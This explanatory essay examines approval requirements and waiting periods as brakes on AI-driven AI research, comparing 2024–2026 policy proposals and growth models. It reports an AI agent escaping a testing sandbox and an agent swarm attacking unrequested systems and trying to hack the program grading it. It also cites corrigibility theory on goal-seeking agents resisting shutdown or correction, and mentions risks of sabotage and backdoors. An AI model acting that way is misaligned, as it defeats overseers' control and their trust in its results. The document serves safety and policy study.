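# Approval requirements for AI self-modification as a brake on a software intelligence explosion

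## How requiring approval could slow AI that builds AI

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do this work even better, and progress accelerates while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. An approval requirement, or gate, prevents an AI-made change or a newly trained model from being used in further AI development until a person or body has cleared it or a set time has passed. Some researchers and company leaders see such a rule as a possible brake on the explosion, because each round of improvement would have to wait for people to allow it.

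The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Good only implied that this process repeats, but Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Each system builds the next, and because skill at AI research is among the things that improve, each is better at building than the one before.

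This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Good's version begins with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. Ord uses the term much more broadly, for any case in which AI helps make better AI, even if humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon taper off.

### The software feedback loop

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It divides the work of AI research between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Engineers write the code for those experiments, watch the runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble data.

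In a simplified turn of the loop, a company gives its best current model a share of both kinds of work. The model writes code for a new training method, for example, tests it on small models, compares the results and keeps what helps. The company then uses these improvements to train its next model. The new model writes better code, needs less correction and finishes each experiment sooner, so the next batch of improvements arrives faster. Some improvements also reduce the computing power needed to run a model, so the same chips can run more copies of the AI researcher.

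A test that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, repeats with each release measures one small part of this. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a gain in real training runs. The comparison between models is still informative because only the model changed between tests.

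AI could also speed up chip design and the construction of chip factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as separate loops and compares their built-in delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and smaller adjustments to an existing model take much less. Getting new chip designs into production takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Physical steps therefore slow the hardware loops even without regulation. The software loop has far less built-in delay, which is why proposals for an artificial brake concentrate on it. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and an approval requirement is meant to keep it from shrinking towards zero.

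It is unclear how strongly the loop will accelerate. Forethought's test is whether doubling research effort more than doubles the resulting improvement, and it put the odds of this for software alone at about even. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced systems or an early plateau. Newer evidence favours at least some acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

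### Approval as a trait of the AI and as a rule for companies

Good's 1965 argument came with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Half a century later, researchers were studying how to meet that condition. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They expected most capable systems to lack this trait by default. An agent that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if people rewrite the goal or switch the agent off, so it has a reason to resist both.

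The paper "Corrigibility" lists four things a corrigible system must do. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates new systems. Approval requirements come from this last condition. Without it, a system could comply when switched off but still build a successor that has no off switch.

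Soares and colleagues required that whatever the system turns into, or builds, must still accept correction, but they did not require permission before every change. A permission rule is a stricter way to meet that condition. The AI alters neither itself nor its successors until its operators agree, so the operators judge whether the altered version would stay correctable. Later writers have kept the concern with successors. The entry on corrigibility in Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, extends it to agents that hand part of their thinking to outside systems. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for agents that create other agents, the chance of a safety violation stays bounded as long as errors in learning and planning are bounded. By contrast, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets aside the preservation of safety measures and concentrates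 on shutdown itself.

In policy, the approval requirement is a rule that binds a company, whatever its AI is disposed to do. Interest in such rules rose sharply in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "pacing" could cover many different measures. Ord's list of possible restrictions runs from careful monitoring and meaningful human control to monthly limits on capability growth, enforced pauses at set capability levels and bans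 on some methods.

Approval rules for companies do not fit perfectly with the theory of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but is unable to, because a clever enough system may find a way around the obstacle. An approval rule is this kind of obstacle whenever a company's AI is uncooperative. The rule also restrains people who have their own reasons to evade it, a problem that the theory of corrigibility did not need to cover.

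Suppose a rule says that no AI may alter itself or its successor without permission. In 2015, that described something only a hypothetical machine could do. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Some of this code filters training data or runs the experiments that shape the next Claude. If Claude repairs a data filter and the next Claude learns from the filtered data, Claude has altered its successor. A strict reading of the rule would therefore treat a large part of ordinary research as self-modification, while a loose reading that covers only a model retraining itself with no human involved would apply to almost nothing a company does today.

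The term "recursive self-improvement" does little to settle which of these readings to use. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in it is supposed to be. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Much current practice lies in between. Anthropic said publicly in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Whoever drafts an approval rule has to decide which of this work needs approval, and that decision determines whether the rule stops a few events a year or thousands a day.

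### Checking and slowing

An approval requirement can catch bad changes, such as a bug, a hidden backdoor or a shift in the model's goals. It can also limit how fast changes are made, whether or not they are bad. These two purposes address different dangers, which the literature treats separately. Toner and colleagues worry that automation will reduce people's ability to understand and control the research and, separately, that it will leave them less time to respond to what the research produces. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) similarly separates sabotage and other changes that are hard to notice from rapid autonomous improvement. Amodei's proposals for legislation also make this division. Mowshowitz (2026) outlines them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, listing testing and auditing as one principle and a speed limit as another.

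An approval requirement can serve to check changes and to slow development, and it can achieve one without the other. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it merges. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The review is useful and adds hardly any delay. A rule that made everyone wait two months without any review would slow development but catch no bugs.

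Catching errors and slowing the loop of AI building AI can be conflicting purposes. A faster reviewer of equal skill is purely a benefit for catching errors, but it weakens approval as a brake, because the time spent on review is what slows the loop. The concern here is slowing, so how well a reviewer catches errors matters mainly because it affects how long an honest review takes and whether people or machines do it.

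### Three forms of gate

Under **per-change approval**, a person must clear each AI-made change before it takes effect. The delay depends on how long changes wait in the queue for review. If AI systems write eight times as many changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, the queue grows, each change gets an eighth of the attention, or fewer kinds of changes require approval.

A **waiting period** bars a newly trained model from AI capabilities research for a fixed number of days, without requiring anyone to examine the model in the meantime. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment and criticises it as far too short. The commitment, as quoted there, covers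 only research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company may put the new model to other uses at once. Since the wait applies once per model, its length does not depend on how many changes went into the model.

A **capability freeze** bars all models above a chosen capability level from capabilities research, however carefully they are used. The company can still train stronger models and continue research with weaker ones. But because the stronger models cannot work as researchers, the part of the loop that compounds stops at the chosen level for as long as the freeze lasts.

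### The argument for the brake

In outline, the case for using a gate to limit speed has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The software feedback loop may come to run faster than safety research, company deliberation and public institutions can follow.
2. A step that takes human time, or a fixed number of days, sets a minimum length for each trip round the loop, however fast the machines become.
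3. People can use the time gained to make the next system safer or to prepare for it.
4. A gate of this kind therefore lowers the risk from a software intelligence explosion.

The premise about speed can hold without the most dramatic forecasts. Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, and that bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of middling ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and expects progress to feel fast even so. If the acceleration turns out to be mild, the premise fails and requiring approval has mostly downsides. Fist and colleagues note that such downsides could include lost economic growth and later cures for disease.

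Suppose the first trip around the loop takes 90 days of machine work, and each later trip takes half as long as the one before. Ten trips then fit into 180 days, and any number of further trips would add less than five hours. If every trip also includes a 30-day human step, ten trips take about 480 days, and each later trip takes at least another 30 days. Ord proves that if the generation time cannot fall below some fixed value, progress cannot become infinite at a finite date, however quickly the improvements grow from one generation to the next. However, a minimum generation time limits only how many steps fit into a year, not how large each step can be.

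A more practical difficulty is that an approval requirement slows the loop only if it holds up a step the loop depends on. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), observe that research continues during a waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The 30 days in the example cause a full 30-day delay only if work stops while people decide. If work continues at nearly the old speed, much of the wait barely delays the company.

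*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers need enough of it at each stage to make sure the systems they build in the next are safe. Fist and colleagues suggest that companies could use a delay to move staff and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. A delay wouldn't guarantee either, and a company could equally use it to prepare a larger jump. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good, but warns that one that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

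The argument also assumes that the approval requirement will still be in place when it matters, but the pressure to loosen it is greatest once it starts to slow development. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up account for more of the delay (Amdahl's law). At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code. Until approval is the slowest step in the loop, loosening the requirement gains a company little, because something else would hold up the work anyway. After that, every hour cut from review takes an hour off the whole loop, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as rapidly as they can, even where they dislike the effects.

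The case for requiring approval therefore depends on how much delay the requirement causes once companies have arranged their research around it, and on whether it stays in place after it becomes the main thing slowing progress.

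## The rules proposed and what their authors and critics say

An approval requirement's exact terms determine how much it slows the loop and how easily a company can get round it. The earliest of the current proposals, which is two sentences long, came from one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing in March 2024. AI scientists from China and the West agreed there on several "red lines" for AI development. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that the signatories included two Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It applies the same rule to an AI that creates new systems at least as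 capable as itself.

The red line applies to every improvement, however small, so read strictly it requires approval for each change. Its two sentences do not specify who must approve, how long approval should take or whether any change is exempt. The requirement for "assistance" may limit speed more than the requirement for "approval", because a person can approve a change by clicking a button, but helping means doing part of the work, and the self-improvement loop can go no faster than that part. The signatories did not say how much help is enough.

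*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* addressed the red line in April 2025, after a two-day workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. Joshua Clymer, Isabella Duan and their co-authors conceded that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear", and proposed four safeguards instead of an approval procedure. They said developers should understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe; be able to detect AI agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs; tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks; and protect their software from theft.

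The first two safeguards should be in place by the time AI agents do most of a company's internal research. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point when losing the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. But they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so nothing has to stop when a company reaches one.

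The paper still contains the beginnings of a standard for approval. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand how their models are made, not merely know the facts, and not to let AI systems assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Applied to approval, this would mean that whoever clears a change must understand the training process, safeguards and risk experiments behind it. Gaining that understanding takes time, which would slow the self-modification loop.

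Without such a standard, requiring human approval may not slow AI self-modification. If an engineer approves a thousand AI-written changes by pressing a button once a day, the company has arguably obtained explicit human approval, but the process takes only a few seconds longer. Requiring the engineer to understand the changes would add a substantial delay, which companies would be strongly tempted to eliminate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a professor, expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" once AI can run complete research cycles, and that companies will then try everything they can to remove the humans.

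### From approving to waiting

By August 2026, some proposals relied on a waiting period instead of an approver's decision. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed four tentative options for US regulation. They wrote for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario forecast *AI 2027*. One option would cap the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. Their best guess was to set the cap by allowing only models that finished training some months earlier, "perhaps 9 months".

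Under this rule, a model that finishes training in January cannot help with AI research until October, though the company may use it for other purposes in the meantime. Nobody has to approve anything, because the waiting period is fixed. On any given day the rule resembles a capability freeze at the level of nine months ago, but the permitted level rises as newer models pass the nine-month mark. Lifland and colleagues wanted to lengthen the period of rapid progress and to delay the point at which an AI inside the company could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. Enforcement would require auditors who can tell when a company is using AI to automate research, and section 1's examples of data filters and experiment code suggest that this will often be hard to judge.

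The simplest of the other options Lifland and colleagues proposed is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside users. A milder version would reserve, for example, 70% of computing power for outside users and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, with limited exceptions. It works as a cap on research compute because only 5% is left for everything else. Lifland and colleagues advised governments to choose either this cap or the nine-month rule. Their ideal was a legal limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging each company. They doubted that a government could run such a system well soon, because risk assessment is subjective and leaves room for incompetence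 or abuse.

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (11 November 2026) sets out a waiting period in more detail. Companies save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Under Wang's rule, a company files a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. For the next X calendar days, the company may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. Changing the weights changes the hash, so a company could not file an early version and then use a better one when the wait ended.

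A legislature would initially set X at 10 days and might later raise it to 90. Wang says a longer wait may be needed because some problems in more capable models take longer to surface, such as those that appear when many copies work together or a task runs for a long time. The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as one checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. Models below a fixed capability floor are exempt. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, it could release a patched model to counter one already causing damage. A standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes the decision.

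Wang's rule bars nearly all internal use, so a company would gain nothing by relabelling capabilities research as something else. But the company is allowed to continue training the checkpoint while it waits. Wang considered also blocking the next round of training but decided against it, because developers might then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused and could produce a bigger jump once training resumed.

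### OpenAI's ceiling on capability

OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on what companies may build, whatever they use it for. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the first version, which Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November. Developers would promise not to pass an agreed level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI首席科学家提议限制AI模型开发，警告AI最快2027年自我加速* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Pachocki named neither the level nor a starting date. He warned that AI could begin accelerating its own development as early as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up.

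Several outlets reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea and then proposed a ceiling as company policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

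Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This is a little harsh, because a company that could not demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop at the threshold. But the threshold may never stop anyone if each company judges its own demonstration.

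OpenAI's best argument is that companies must share a limit before it can be strict, because otherwise the cautious ones fall behind. It also has some evidence that it is willing to stop. The company reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment.

### Amodei's speed limit

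The second part of Amodei's essay on pacing came out on the same day as OpenAI's post. Lifland (2026) quotes the essay's passage on waiting periods in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei wants to prevent fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it.

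Amodei proposes a waiting period to separate self-improvement from the routine use of AI in research. The rule would depend on the age of the model doing the research, so no one would have to decide task by task what counts as self-improvement. A company could use an older model to write as much research code as it likes, but it could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models until the wait was over. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's comparison with a nuclear reactor, in which the waiting period is "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

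The wait ends without anyone approving the model, but a separate principle would let the government block the training, internal use or sale of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgement calls. Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgement calls, given the present state of risk assessment. Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees.

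The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves room for evasion. A company could improve its models in many small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait. In forecasting the rule's effect, Lifland assumes that it covers every incremental improvement, and calls this assumption generous. Wang's proposal deals with this better because it compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait, so small steps add up until they trigger a new wait.

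Anthropic's own trial is a 14-day wait that starts when a frontier-advancing model finishes training. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that may grow longer. The article also reports that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next models in November but has put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and says no particular incident prompted the decision. If progress is unsatisfactory by January, Anthropic will extend the delay.

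This makes the pretraining delay a kind of approval requirement in which the company is its own approver. It applies once, to one generation of models, and researchers can keep using existing models to develop better methods while they wait. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks the delay would slow capabilities less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic maintained that wait throughout the period of rapid automation.

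Other writers would make a model's public release a condition of using it in research. On 24 November, in *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposed that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. On 2 December, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposed a similar amendment to Amodei's rule. Under the amendment, no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel expects this to help people find and fix alignment problems. Brinton worries that the gap between internal and public models hides progress and needlessly intensifies the race, but accepts that closing it would not slow development enough by itself.

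Under these rules, companies would give up more by being cautious about public release. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Under Brinton's or Patel's rule, those models could do no capabilities research in the meantime. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post connected with the AI Futures Project, supports part of this reasoning by arguing against holding back public release unless companies also delay development and internal use.

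Among the main proposals, only the 2024 red line and OpenAI's ceiling require someone to be satisfied before work continues. The others mostly depend on how much time has passed.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who clears it | How long it lasts | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | An AI copying or improving itself, or creating a system at least as capable | A human, not further specified | Until approval | No stated exemptions |
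| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | A model finishing training | Nobody; auditors check compliance | Perhaps 9 months | Uses other than AI research |
| Wang, November 2026 | A checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait | Nobody, except an auditor in emergencies | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Safety testing and further training |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | A model about to pass a capability threshold | Not specified | Until the company shows enough safeguards | Development below the threshold |
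| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | Nobody; an agency may lengthen the wait | 60 to 90 days at first | Uses other than improving future frontier models |
| Anthropic's trial, November 2026 | A model that advances the frontier | Nobody | 14 days | Uses other than improving future models |
| Patel, December 2026 | A new model | Nobody | At least 90 days of public use | Public use |

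### How much slowing is enough

Amodei argues for slowing down because of two developments in 2026. AI began to speed up its own development markedly around the summer. Then, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

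When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, so time spent studying them is now much more valuable. An extra year or two to advance alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even so, Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not reach those capabilities first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes companies can build AI safely. According to Amodei, Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

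The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods, as Amodei does, but disagrees with him about almost everything they are supposed to achieve. Lifland calls them promising but wants a longer one, since by the group's modelling a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The group does not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI doing much of the safety research. It thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and will therefore probably require an international agreement.

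Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would have US companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan answers Amodei's worry about authoritarian states more directly than a simple call to stop would, though it depends on a deal that may never happen.

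The main disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If a year or two of extra work is enough, several modest delays might provide a useful part of that time. If the work takes a decade, a 90-day wait is mostly practice for something larger, and Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day trial partly as practice. Amodei's own proposals look weak even on the shorter estimate. Gould and Bostock point out that the suggested waiting period would not provide the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Mowshowitz doubts the shorter estimate, and regards even the best safety practice that Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry as "woefully inadequate".

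Häggström rejects choosing a safer speed. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. Slowing to 50 still leaves the car heading for the edge, so the driver needs to stop. After Amodei gave figures for the plan, Häggström decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison than slowing to 50. If six more generations of Claude were enough to take AI beyond human control, and all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, Anthropic's trial would delay that loss of control by 84 days.

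Häggström also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. The comparison with the fog is persuasive if the danger would arrive suddenly and without warning. Amodei's position depends on current models already providing useful warnings, and on a company being able to learn from them while it continues development. If one company stopped alone, the others would also continue, but Häggström thinks raising the alarm would justify stopping anyway.

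Critics think limits of this kind do harm. President Trump has consistently opposed broad restrictions on AI development, as 凤凰网 notes. A researcher at a leading AI company, whom Field and colleagues interviewed, explained the objection in more detail. Any threshold set now might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" once AI reached it, and banning further progress might then mean "actively harming ourselves." The researcher did not oppose all regulation and wanted rules that could change with the technology. Others in the study preferred mandatory reporting to any fixed limit.

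Several more of the interviewees' objections strengthen this case. A precise red line tends to miss the danger that prompted it, because the things a regulator can measure are only loosely connected with an intelligence explosion, while a vague one is nearly impossible to enforce. Some interviewees thought that serious enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Delay also harms people. Amodei explains the urgency of building AI by telling how his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and an opponent of all limits could use the same story with equal force against the waiting period.

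The strength of the objection depends on the rule. A ceiling like OpenAI's could prevent a useful, harmless model from being built, perhaps for years, if nobody could produce the required evidence. The objection is much weaker against Amodei's waiting period, because a company could use its new model for medical research as soon as training ended. Patients would lose only what the delayed successors might have discovered sooner.

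## Growth models: how fast the loop would run without a gate

Whether a 90-day wait is long or short depends on how much AI development would otherwise happen in that time. Economists and AI forecasters estimate this with growth models adapted from research on how technology advances in whole economies. Most of these models describe companies whose AI systems work on their successors with no approval step. The results range from a brief speedup to a decade of progress within a year.

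### The standard model

Most of the models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Ord writes as:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth of A falls over time.

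Full automation of AI research changes this, because the number of researchers then depends on the software. A company with C units of computing power can run more AI researchers on the same chips whenever its software becomes more efficient, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since the hardware is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which economists call k. The exponent 1+λ−β is the returns parameter, r. The equation therefore reduces to:

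dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the starting speed, and r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| Value of r | How A grows | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In a straight line | Twice as long |
| 0.5 | With the square of time | 41% longer |
| 1 | Exponentially | The same |
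| 1.05 | Faster than exponentially | 3% shorter |
| 1.39 | Faster than exponentially | 24% shorter |

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. At r = 1.39, the whole series takes about 4.2 times as long as the first doubling. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, because some limit would stop the process first. The prediction of infinity also depends on assuming that dA/dt is a power of A. If dA/dt were A log(A) instead, growth would eventually outpace every exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time.

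Many papers report the returns ratio, λ/β, instead of the exponent and call it r too. Both are above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values generally differ. For example, a returns ratio of 1.2 can go with an exponent of only 1.05.

### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) forecasts progress after full automation, explicitly assuming that nobody pauses to understand developments, check safety or assess legal risk. It supposes that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much research labour. Computing power stays constant, and because experiments need it too, Forethought attributes only half of software progress to labour, which halves λ in the exponent.

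Forethought ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for four inputs:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- The returns ratio starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, and the returns ratio falls towards zero on the way.
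- Doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the pace of progress by between 11% and 52%.

In about 60% of the runs, AI made more than three years of progress in less than one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. Forethought defines a year of progress by the recent combined pace of hardware and software, and assumes that each contributed half. Software alone therefore has to make six years of progress at its recent pace to produce three years of overall AI progress.

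At the median values, the exponent is about 1.05, so the feedback adds little speed. Most of the compression comes from the eightfold jump at the start, which would produce four years' worth of overall progress if it lasted a year. A gate that prevented only the later acceleration would still permit most of the forecast progress. A capability freeze below full automation would prevent the jump while the freeze lasted, whereas a waiting period would only postpone it.

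The size of the jump is partly guesswork. When a survey asked five AI researchers how much faster AI progress would become, their answers averaged a factor of 5. When it asked about each source of speed separately, the average rose to 14. Forethought converts these answers to factors of 10 and 28 for software alone. It chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

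### What the estimates of returns rest on

No company has fully automated its research, so researchers estimate the returns to research effort from historical data. They compare how many times AI software doubled in efficiency with how many times the research effort behind it doubled. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, a returns ratio of about 1.4.

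Forethought starts from this figure and adjusts it five times. It doubles the ratio to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, then raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. It lowers the ratio to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because some past discoveries depended on ever larger hardware. Finally, it lowers the ratio to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before full automation arrives. Moderately larger reductions would put the result below 1, where progress slows down.

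Ho and Whitfill say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. Their central estimates of the returns ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, but the plausible range extends below 1 in two of those areas.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Its co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It averages the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives r = 1.39, and assumes that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, roughly the current pace. In this calculation, progress becomes ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

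A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. λ is supposed to capture duplicated work, which should make the increase less than double. If λ were 0.6, as Forethought assumes, and the returns ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. Forecasters can therefore agree that the loop accelerates and still disagree widely about how long a gate would need to delay it.

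Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model lets quantity replace quality, so that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

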